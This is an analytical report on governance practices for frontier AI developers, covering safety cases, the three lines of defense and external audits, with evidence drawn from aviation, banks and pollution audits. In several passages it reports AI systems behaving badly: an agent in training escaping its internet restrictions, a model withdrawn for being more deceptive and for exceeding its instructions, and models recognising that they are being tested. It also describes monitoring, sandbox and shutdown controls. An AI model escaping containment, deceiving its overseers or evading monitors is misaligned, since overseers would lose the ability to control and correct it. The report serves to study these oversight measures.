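Attempts to quantify confidence in safety arguments have also had little success. Graydon and Holloway (2017), two NASA researchers, reviewed proposed methods for calculating how confident a reader should be in an assurance case. They found that advocates usually supported a method with a single worked example, and that the methods could produce implausible results when applied to other examples. A developer that reports 99 percent confidence in its safety case may therefore have little reason to trust that figure.

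Leveson's complaint about evidence still stands. Her complaint about bias is a good reason to assign a challenger, so the minimum version includes one. Without a challenger, a written safety case could easily be worse than having none.

### What changes with AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues, is one of the papers that brought the method to AI companies. It proposes that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Development includes designing, training and fine-tuning a model and adding safeguards. A system is "safe enough" if it does not pose an unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide which risks are acceptable. The proposal divides a case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear what a good case for a frontier model would look like.

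In another 2024 paper, Clymer and colleagues suggested arguments that a safety case could use. A developer could argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent it from causing one, or that it can be trusted despite being capable of great harm. If AI systems become credible advisers on safety, the developer might also defer to their judgment. The inability argument is the easiest to test, but it no longer holds once models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

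Anthropic and Google DeepMind took up the idea early. AISI reported that Anthropic included "affirmative cases" in a sketch of its policy for more dangerous models, and that Google DeepMind planned a "safety case with red team validation" for one of its levels of protection. AISI also said that nobody could yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. Researchers did not know how to word the top claim, how to quantify their confidence, or how far test results would hold in new situations.

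Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, argue that AI researchers adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Aviation engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep it up to date until the aircraft retires. Most proposals for AI start with a finished model and rely on tests to argue that it is safe to deploy. They point out that an aircraft's safety also depends on careful choices made by engineers throughout its design, so getting through testing without a crash is only part of the evidence that it is safe.

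A safety case that covered development would address different questions. For biological weapons, Feakins and colleagues start with the training data, which may contain dangerous knowledge, then consider what later training can suppress and which guardrails must handle the rest. They also object to an AI safety case template that uses test results to support the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining how the results support it. In the example above, following that template would mean listing the 300 failed escapes without explaining why they apply to a model that does not exist yet.

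The criticism is fair to much of the research, but less so to Buhl and colleagues, who included development in their definition and briefly discussed the later life of a system. Events have also supported the criticism. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The Hugging Face incident happened during a test, so a safety case written for the product's release would have come too late.

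However, the comparison with aircraft is limited, because engineers can often predict how a change to a wing will affect the way it flies, while AI developers can describe every step of a training run and still be surprised by the resulting model. A record of careful development is therefore weaker evidence in AI than in aviation, and safety cases for AI have to rely more on tests. Feakins and colleagues offer a conceptual argument and a worked diagram, but they do not test whether covering development in a safety case leads to safer models.

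Bloomfield and Rushby reach a different conclusion in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). Traditional assurance requires a thorough understanding of critical components, which they consider infeasible for AI, so they prefer to trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that engineers can understand. For example, it is easier to show that a network cable is disconnected than to show what a model intends. This advice suits training, when a model can work in isolation, but is harder to follow once employees want the model to use the internet, because a system that can recognize a harmful action among thousands of ordinary ones will probably need AI too. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this difficulty and suggest using several different guards so that a single error does not defeat them all.

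Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the July incident, has a more basic objection. Feakins and colleagues report his view that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" (they make people reason worse) and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. In a 2025 essay, he also argued that if extremely capable AI arrived within about four years, AI companies were unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases, which show a very low risk of catastrophe. If he is right, a company that insists on having a safety case would have to either stop or lower its standard for what counts as one.

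Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is describing "paper safety", where the document merely approves a decision someone has already made. That answers the point about evidence, but authors are still under pressure. An employee who has to finish a document called a safety case before an expensive training run can start knows which conclusion the company wants. One remedy is to treat a safety case as complete even if it concludes that the authors could not show the run to be safe. Senior managers would then have to accept the risk openly or change the plan.

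### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

OpenAI published early guidelines on September 28, 2026, eight days after an agent in training got past its internet restrictions. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that AI cases could easily match the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deploying a model inside or outside the company. They therefore begin with training, which most research on AI safety cases had neglected.

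The technical part covers training, containment of the agents and monitoring. AI agents and employees check the training tasks for ways to earn a high grade by cheating. Developers track whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, and set thresholds beyond which the run cannot continue. Automated graders do not see the model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good might learn to hide what it is doing. Developers use checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack the sandbox. These tests would help with the weakest link in the example above if the checkpoints came from the run the case covers.

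The rules for making decisions are closer to what other industries do. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language report on the guidelines, describes four main elements:

- A dissent report. Someone other than the authors looks for holes in the case and gives an independent assessment of the risk, and the training team has to reply.
- Individual vetoes. The senior leaders who review the case include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can stop the run.
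- An automatic pause. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the affected run stops.
- Personal accountability. The senior leaders in charge of a run answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.

If someone finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security hole, the company starts its plan to pause all affected runs. Its board safety committee and auditors also get access to the case.

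The dissent report directly addresses the danger of confirmation bias, and requiring a reply makes it harder to ignore. Individual vetoes are valuable because a worried leader doesn't need to win a vote. If three reviewers each had an independent 50 percent chance of noticing a fatal flaw, there would be an 87.5 percent chance that at least one noticed it. The true figure would be lower, since the reviewers read the same document and work for the same company. They may also hesitate to delay a run that their colleagues have spent months preparing.

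Holding leaders accountable for incidents in their performance reviews gives them a reason to prevent incidents, but also a reason to classify them as minor. The blogger thezvi suggests in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that a model's attempt to misbehave should count as an incident even if something prevents it or the model gives up. A clear rule like this would leave leaders less room to downplay incidents.

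thezvi praises the list and would add more people with the power of veto, including board members and technical staff. But he worries about its reliance on enumeration, and does not think that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. The Nimrod supports his concern, because a team can work through a long list of hazards and still misjudge the one that matters.

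In September, OpenAI said the guidelines were still being put into practice. In a November 18 post, it reported that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. It acknowledged that these requirements slow the release of new models. The company also has its strongest models repeatedly try to escape the sandbox. According to IT之家, it has built a "Control Room" that can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each project to build its own off switch. Anyone writing a safety case can test that shutdown time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying that reviews by outside assessors will complement its safety cases.

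The speed of an off switch is easier to verify than the quality of a dissent report. A company can require a report before every run and receive only mild ones. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, had helped write a 2024 paper on safety cases for AI systems that scheme against their developers. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the company blamed violations of its policy on sensitive information and denied that the dismissals were related to raising concerns. The researchers warned that their dismissal could discourage others from speaking openly. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the next person assigned to write a dissent report may wonder how much criticism is safe.

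Safety cases could also become harder to abandon. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists safety evidence before release among ten gaps in AI regulation. The Greek outlet InfoCom reported in December that OpenAI's leaders had proposed common standards requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the standards. Common standards would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful, but they could also fix the format of a safety case before anyone knows which format works.

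### Scoring the minimum version

At minimum, the developer writes a safety case before each major training run or release and assigns someone to challenge it. A few pages may be enough if they state the scope, the main hazards, the claims and the evidence. The challenger should not report to the person in charge of the run, and needs access to the original test results as well as the authors' summary. A named manager answers the objections in writing before deciding whether to proceed, and the case lists the changes that would require a new decision.

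If three people each spent two weeks writing and a challenger spent one week reviewing, a case would take seven weeks of work. A company with six major runs and releases a year would need 42 weeks, or roughly one full-time employee. The reviews could also delay work by up to six weeks over the year, although some could take place while engineers prepare the run. This assumes that the company already does the tests. If writing the case reveals that nobody has tested an important claim, the company could need much more time and money, but the benefit could also be much greater.

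The practice reduces harm only if the authors or the challenger notice a serious hazard, a manager acts on it, and the action works. Managers have sometimes acted on bad news. OpenAI, for example, canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. But nobody has publicly documented a challenger at an AI developer finding a serious hazard that the safety case's authors had missed, which is the step that failed with the Nimrod.

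A developer could test whether challengers find flaws in a safety case by hiding a known flaw in a practice case. Twenty such trials would be enough to distinguish a challenger who finds 15 of the flaws from one who finds two, but not to show how many accidents the method prevents. If challengers rarely found the flaws, the developer should change the procedure or drop it.

| Criterion | Score | Range | Reason |
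|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 3 | 2–4 | The writing takes few people, but review before every major run or release can add several weeks of delay a year. |
| Reversibility | 4 | 3–5 | A company can drop a voluntary internal procedure before its next run, although withdrawing a public commitment would take longer. |
| Plausibility of mechanism | 3 | 2–4 | Each step is plausible, but nobody has publicly shown that an assigned challenger at an AI developer finds serious hazards the authors missed. |
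| Evidence from other fields | 1 | 1–2 | Researchers have barely measured the effect on accidents, and the offshore record is both confounded and based on stable installations under a regulator, so the low score reflects missing studies more than null results. |

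## Three lines of defense

A safety case covers one training run or release at a time, while the three lines of defense model, which most banks use, assigns responsibility for risk all year round. The people whose work creates a risk are the first line, the specialists who oversee them are the second, and the internal auditors who check both are the third. The auditors work for the company but report to its board of directors, so the managers they examine cannot easily suppress the findings.

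### Following one decision

Suppose a research team has trained a new model and wants 500 colleagues to use it. The model will have access to the company's code, internal messages and the internet. The research lead is the named risk owner. She lists what could go wrong, such as the model copying passwords out of the code or breaking into another company's website. Her team limits the model to read-only access to the code, sets up monitoring and writes a plan for switching everything off. She is accountable if the model still does damage.

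The company's risk function set its limits before the research lead applied to launch. One of them is that no model gets internet access unless a monitor covers everything the model does. A risk specialist tests the monitor instead of relying on the team's summary, and finds that it covers live conversations but not the tasks that agents run overnight. The research lead wants to launch now and fix the gap later. She cannot overrule the risk function, so she can either launch without internet access or take the dispute to the chief executive.

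The internal auditor stays out of the decision because he may have to judge it later. Six months later, he takes a random sample of the cases where staff gave a model new access and checks whether the risk function approved each one and whether the monitor was running. If staff skipped the review in 5 percent of cases, a sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, while a sample of ten has a 40 percent chance. He reports the result to a committee of the board, which gives management a deadline for fixing any problems, and he later checks whether management met it.

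An audit like this can uncover a weakness that affects many decisions, but it usually comes too late to stop any one of them. For most decisions, only the first two lines can catch a mistake in time.

An auditor with little knowledge of AI might have found one weakness behind the Hugging Face incident, the lack of monitoring on the tests, by comparing a list of the company's tests with a list of what the monitors covered. But the auditor would have had to choose to examine monitoring before July, and auditors tend to look where they already expect trouble.

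### The 2013 model and its 2020 revision

The model's origins are unclear. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, mentions theories that it came from the military or sport. He found a similar approach in a 1999 paper by the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, and one of the first explicit mentions in a 2003 report by the UK's financial regulator. Regulators began recommending the model widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

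The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, published the best-known version of the three lines model in 2013. Operating managers are responsible for the risks, compliance and risk departments oversee those risks, and internal auditors give the board independent assurance, which is an evidence-based opinion on whether the controls work. External auditors and regulators are outside the three lines.

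In 2020 the IIA revised the model and dropped "of defense" from its name. The new version gives the board a more prominent place and covers how a company achieves its goals as well as how it avoids losses. It treats the first two lines as parts of management and lets a company combine them or keep them separate. Only internal audit has to remain independent of management.

That flexibility suits a small company in which the same few experts build and review the safeguards, but it also lets people review their own work, which the model was meant to prevent. The minimum version therefore keeps the risk function separate, as in 2013.

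Companies have adopted the model widely. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75 percent of those who knew the model said their organization followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88 percent overall and 96 percent among financial institutions. Wide adoption is poor evidence that the model works, because companies also adopt it on regulators' recommendation or to copy each other.

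### How the lines fail

The UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which investigated British banks after traders rigged a key interest rate, concluded in 2013 that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security. It found that responsibilities had become blurred, that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money, and that much of the work of these staff had become box-ticking. Reputability (2013), a blog on corporate risk, complained that the Basel Committee still called the model sound after it had failed to prevent the crisis.

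Schuett considers past crises only weak evidence against the model, because the banks may have implemented it badly. That is possible, but the argument has the same drawback here as it does when defenders of safety cases use it.

Wells Fargo, a large US bank, had all three lines when employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened huge numbers of accounts that customers had not asked for. An investigation for the bank's board found in 2017 that, in the second line, the retail division's risk officer reported to the head of that division and central control departments often deferred to the business. Internal auditors, the third line, had generally judged the relevant controls effective.

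Even a risk specialist with plenty of authority is of little use if she lacks the expertise to defend her objections to a researcher. Schuett also cites a warning from research on banks that the second line may not realize it sees only what the first line chooses to show it.

The lines can also weaken each other if each relaxes because it expects the other to catch mistakes. Suppose a research team working alone would miss 20 percent of serious problems. If a risk function independently misses 20 percent too, only 4 percent get past both. But if both relax and each misses half, 25 percent get past both, which is more than the research team would miss alone. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much people at AI developers relax when they know someone else will check.

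Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, proposed another line. By Schuett's account, they identified four weaknesses:

- Companies reward the first line for profit more than for caution.
- The second line is too close to the people it oversees.
- The second line often lacks the skills to challenge them.
- Internal audit depends on the knowledge and experience of individual auditors.

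Their fourth line consists of outside auditors and government supervisors, who would work closely with internal audit. The RENFORCE Blog (2016) of Utrecht University, where Minto worked, explains that closer cooperation between internal and external controllers could compensate for the original model's shortcomings. Outsiders may well notice problems that an intimidated employee will not report. But a fourth line does not make the second line more expert, and it gives everyone else one more group to rely on to catch problems.

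Banks have struggled to keep the lines distinct. According to Risk.net's *The three lines of defence*, HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander were among those that revised their frameworks by adding intermediate lines or assigning staff to lines by what they do instead of by department. Some banks placed risk controllers inside trading teams to make traders think more about risk, and found this expensive. One senior risk manager at a large US bank estimated that the three-lines model was about 80 percent of the way to maturity, up from 30 percent three or four years earlier. An AI developer that copies the model should expect to spend some years adjusting it.

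### Evidence from banks

The best-known evidence in favor comes from Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They studied the 74 largest publicly listed US bank holding companies, which held 78 percent of the banking system's assets. They used company filings to build an index of how strong each bank's risk management was. The index covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among the five highest-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also included how often the board's risk committee met and whether its members had worked in banking.

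Ellul and Yerramilli then compared the index with tail risk, the danger of heavy losses in a crisis. They measured it as a bank's average share-price loss on the US stock market's worst 5 percent of days. Between 2000 and 2008, a rise of one standard deviation in a bank's index was associated with a fall of 0.62 standard deviations in its tail risk the following year. Banks with a high index in 2006 also held fewer risky mortgage securities when the crisis came and had a smaller share of bad loans. The 2012 version of the paper, which covered 1995 to 2010, also found lower tail risk at banks that had scored higher on the index.

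The analysis follows each bank over time, so permanent differences between banks cannot explain the result, but a change in attitude could. A bank that becomes more cautious may give its risk officer a raise and sell its riskiest assets in the same year, without either causing the other. Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledge this possibility, which they call the risk-culture hypothesis. They tried to correct for it with a statistical method that uses each bank's earlier history, but the method works only if conditions three or more years earlier have no separate effect on risk today.

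A better test came from the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking reform of 2010. It required banks with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Some banks therefore had to make these changes whether or not they had become more cautious. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used the law as a natural experiment and found that neither the committee nor the officer had a causal effect on a bank's risk.

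*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, by Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, likewise finds that setting up a committee does not lower a bank's risk on average, but argues that committees can still be valuable. This makes sense for a bank, which earns money by taking risks and may want a committee that helps it choose them well. It is less reassuring for outsiders who would bear the harm from an AI accident.

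The two sets of results may be compatible. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much power a risk officer had, using pay as a rough measure, whereas the law only required banks to fill the post. Banks that appointed someone because they had to may not have listened to that person. If so, an AI developer would gain little from just appointing a chief risk officer, and more from giving that officer the right to stop a launch. Alternatively, the correlation could be misleading and the null result correct.

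Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the full model reduces risk, and none of the studies here tested all three lines together. One study of the 500 largest Danish companies linked first- and second-line practices to better financial performance, which is weak evidence about safety. For internal audit, he cites a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited business units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. Their perception may be right, but going through an audit could make managers feel safer even if the risk had not fallen.

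### Schuett's proposals for AI developers

Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, describes who could fill each line at an AI company. In the first line, research leads would be responsible for the risks of their projects, with middle managers above them and an executive, such as the chief scientific officer, at the top. He advises against splitting the top responsibility between several executives, because each may assume that another is in charge. A chief risk officer would lead the second line, supported by legal and compliance staff.

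He would generally not give second-line work to existing safety, ethics or policy teams, since they rarely see risk management as their job. This advice is hard to follow at a frontier AI developer, where safety researchers are often the only people who can tell whether a monitor works. A risk function that hired mainly from banks would be independent but lack that expertise. One compromise is to lend safety researchers to the risk function for a year at a time. They would report to the chief risk officer and never review safeguards they helped build.

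Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues for the third line. His 2024 revision says that, judging by public information, no frontier AI developer seemed to have an internal audit function. Large technology companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet have internal auditors, but he found that they often neglect the risks AI poses to society.

He mainly argues that some safety measures seem sound when written down but fail in practice, and that nobody will notice unless it is someone's job to check. For example, developers have promised to pause if their safeguards are inadequate, but a pause is so expensive that the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are fine. An internal auditor can attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether they reached that conclusion honestly.

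The auditor would also give the board its own source of information. Most directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information. Schuett does not claim that an auditor would have changed the outcome, and too little information is public to know whether one would have.

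His last argument is that employees could report misconduct to an internal auditor. The auditor is independent of their managers but still inside the company, so employees can discuss secret research without leaking it. This may matter more since October, when safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed warned that others might stop speaking openly. However, employees would have to believe that the auditor could protect them, and a new auditor has no record of doing so.

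Schuett acknowledges the drawbacks. Audits annoy busy people and can delay a release by weeks or months if they uncover a flaw in the risk assessment. Senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors who are officially independent. Few people know both auditing and AI, so companies would have to train auditors in AI, AI specialists in auditing, or both.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests making scarce expertise go further by distinguishing between audits of the model, of the systems around it (such as monitoring and access controls) and of governance (who decides and who can object). Model audits give the most direct information about dangerous capabilities, but they need rare specialists, slow releases and go out of date fastest. System audits can draw on ordinary IT auditing skills. Governance audits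 cost the least and stay valid longest.

These ratings are judgments, but they fit the July incident fairly well. The missing monitors were a gap in the system, and the poor flow of information between teams was a governance problem. An auditor could have examined both without evaluating the research model.

Gomez and colleagues favor an internal head of audit who can bring in outside specialists and decide how much secret information each one sees. They also warn that yearly audits may be too infrequent. They put the gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so an annual report could describe controls from three models ago. More frequent audits take more of developers' time, so the best compromise is probably to check monitoring every few months and governance once a year.

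### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord contains four layers of controls and audits. These layers resemble the three lines model but do not match it exactly.

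| Layer of the accord | Closest part of the three lines model | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment | First line | Who owns each risk |
| An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | A mixture of the second and third lines | Whether the team is independent of management |
| An outside auditor or evaluator | Beyond the IIA's three lines, but part of Arndorfer and Minto's fourth | Who qualifies as independent |
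| An independent board committee that receives the reports | The board's oversight role | What the committee must do about a serious finding |

The second layer is the weak point. A team that makes sure controls work and problems get fixed is doing management's job, so it cannot also give the board an independent opinion of the result. The accord's text, published in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), has the board committee receive reports from "internal and external auditors" but does not provide for a separate internal audit function, so a company could satisfy it by giving one group both jobs. The direct reports to the board committee are a strength because they let that group bypass a manager who ignores it.

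These commitments are all voluntary. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the accord creates no legal duty, penalty or supervising agency, although the commitments could later become law. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that some commentators have questioned how strict and clear the proposed controls are.

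The main development since then is a timetable the companies agreed to on December 3. They will form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards they need are in place. Without standards, an auditor can report that a control exists but has trouble arguing that it is inadequate.

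OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its main public account of its responsibilities under the new AI laws, dates from May 2026, before the accord. It makes one OpenAI company responsible for complying with California's law and another for complying with the EU's Code of Practice, but doesn't name a person as risk owner. Legal and compliance reviews, which are second-line work, check that staff follow the framework. OpenAI assesses the framework at least once a year and presents important changes to a board committee. The framework includes no internal audit function to check the reviewers.

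OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases fill some of the gaps for training runs. The accountable leaders are in effect risk owners, and the head of safety, who has a veto, is in effect a second line with real authority. An internal auditor would still be useful for checking whether the head of safety uses the veto and whether anyone holds the leaders accountable in practice.

### Scoring the minimum version

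The minimum version needs a named owner for each major risk, a risk function that can block a decision until the chief executive settles the dispute, and an internal auditor whom only the board can dismiss. A developer might start with four risk specialists, one auditor and a budget for outside experts. If the risk function reviewed 100 decisions a year and spent two working days on each, the reviews would occupy about one specialist full-time, and the other three could set limits and test safeguards. Most decisions would wait a few days, but a serious objection could delay a launch for weeks.

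The smallest AI companies could share an auditor or hire one part-time. Giving the second-line job to the research lead's deputy would be unwise, because it would recreate the Wells Fargo problem.

A company can easily disband a small team, but other commitments make backing out slower. The EU's Code requires companies that sign it to assign responsibility for assessing their risk management and to report the results to the board, but lets them choose who does the assessment. A company that signed the accord would also break a public promise if it dropped its internal team.

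Schuett doubts that anyone could run randomized trials on such changes, but a small trial within one company looks possible. A developer with 20 research teams could audit ten, chosen at random, in the first six months, then compare how often each group followed the risk function's limits. The trial would measure compliance rather than accidents, and news of the audits might change how the other ten teams behave. It would still be better evidence than any AI developer has published. A company should also count how often the risk function changes a decision and how often the auditor tells the board something it did not know. If both numbers stay at zero for a year while problems keep surfacing elsewhere, the three lines are having no practical effect.

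| Criterion | Score | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 3 | 2–3 | The practice needs a small dedicated team, and the experience of banks suggests that such teams grow. |
| Reversibility | 3 | 2–4 | A company can reassign the staff within months, but public promises and the EU's Code make it slower to abandon the whole structure. |
| Plausibility of mechanism | 3 | 2–3 | Each step is plausible, but banks have often had second lines too weak to challenge anyone, and no AI developer has shown that its own would do better. |
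| Evidence from other fields | 1 | 1–2 | Banks with powerful risk officers had lower tail risk, but a natural experiment found no effect from requiring the post, and share-price losses are a different kind of harm from AI accidents, so the low score reflects a null result as well as missing studies. |

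## External audits and inspections

An internal auditor reports to the board but is still paid by the company. An external auditor works for a separate organization, which should make it easier to deliver bad news. Inspectors do similar work but are usually employed by a government and can impose penalties. Auditors and inspectors look for weaknesses before an accident, while accident investigators arrive afterward.

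In most industries, the company that needs an audit chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one next year. This gives the auditor a reason to be lenient in order to keep the client. Researchers have measured both the benefit of outside scrutiny and the harm from this conflict of interest, so the evidence for audits is better than that for safety cases or the three lines of defense.

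### What an auditor receives, tests and reports

Evaluators test a model by giving it questions or tasks and analyzing what it does. An audit of a company covers more: *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts use confidential information to check whether a developer's safety claims are true and whether its practices meet a set standard.

Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model for hacking ability before employees can use it. An auditor receives a list of the company's models, including research models it will never release. She also gets records of who approved each model, reports of past incidents, and access to the models with their safeguards on and off. She repeats some of the company's tests to check the results, and confirms that employees are using the same model the company tested. Then she asks engineers whether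 anyone ever skips the tests when a deadline is close.

The external auditor's report describes what she examined, what she concluded and why, how confident she is, and what the company would not let her see. The company can correct factual errors in the draft but should not be able to change her conclusions. The board gets the full report, and the public gets a version with the secrets removed.

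Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which an accurate test of one model can give a false picture of the company:

- Evaluators test the best-known product while a riskier model runs inside the company.
- The company changes the model's tools or filters after the test.
- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together, for example when an agent combines many harmless-looking actions.
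- The public product is secure, but the computers that store the model are not.

The Hugging Face incident is an example of the first of these, because tests of OpenAI's public products would probably have missed the research model behind most of the activity.

Auditors still need model tests, but the science behind them is weak. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to know whether a model's results hold outside the test settings. An auditor can therefore be more certain that a company ran its tests properly than that the tests would reveal every danger.

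### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The cost figures are rough estimates, and the dates are their forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; one system and a few internal documents | Gaps between the documents and what staff do | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
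| AAL-2 | Several months; several systems, decision records and staff interviews | Problems outside the sample, or deliberate fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models and continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Permanent; several audit teams, surprise inspections and checks on hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

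They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The levels are useful because two companies could both announce that they had passed an audit even if one gave the auditor three weeks and the other a year. A higher level means only that the auditor's conclusion is more reliable, and that conclusion could be that the company is unsafe.

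The paper is a proposal and doesn't test whether audits reduce harm. Several of its authors work for organizations such as METR and Apollo Research, which assess AI developers and would gain work if companies adopted the proposal.

### Random inspections in California

Inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, so the workplaces they visit may have more injuries than others even if inspections reduce injuries. AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate.

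California's workplace safety agency had to choose some workplaces for inspection at random, which offered a way around this problem. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared how injuries changed over time at 409 randomly inspected workplaces and at 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen.

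Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs than the control group. The researchers found no effect on employment or wages, and no sign that inspections hurt sales, credit ratings or a firm's chances of staying in business.

Random selection is a good reason to believe the inspections caused the improvement. The study doesn't show which part of an inspection mattered, because every inspected workplace got the visit, the list of violations and the threat of a penalty together. It also compared inspection only with no inspection, so it doesn't show whether a private auditor would have done as well as a government inspector.

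### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, tested a change in who hires private auditors. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to have a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times a year to measure pollution and sends a report to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But the plant chose and paid the auditor.

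Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial with 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
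- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more, with fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

The repeat measurements showed that the old system was unreliable. Its auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for one important air pollutant, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

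The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement came from how the firms worked, not from the researchers having found more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The dirtiest plants probably made the largest cuts because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half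 times the limit.

The size of the reduction is less certain than the improvement in reporting. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 percent of readings shrinks the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine because those plants also had high readings at other times. They tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

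The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four parts, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The bonus for accuracy probably helped, since reported pollution jumped when it began. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts also depend on each other. Auditors could take a higher fee without doing better work, and repeat measurements would do less good if plants could still choose lenient auditors. Together, the parts gave auditors a financial reason to report honestly. If an auditor invents ten readings and each has an independent 20 percent chance of a repeat measurement, there is an 89 percent chance that engineers check at least one.

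### From factories to AI developers

Both studies dealt with harm that people could count or measure. Nobody can check an auditor's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by measuring the risk again. A year without an accident would not prove the estimate right either, so it is hard to reward auditors for accuracy.

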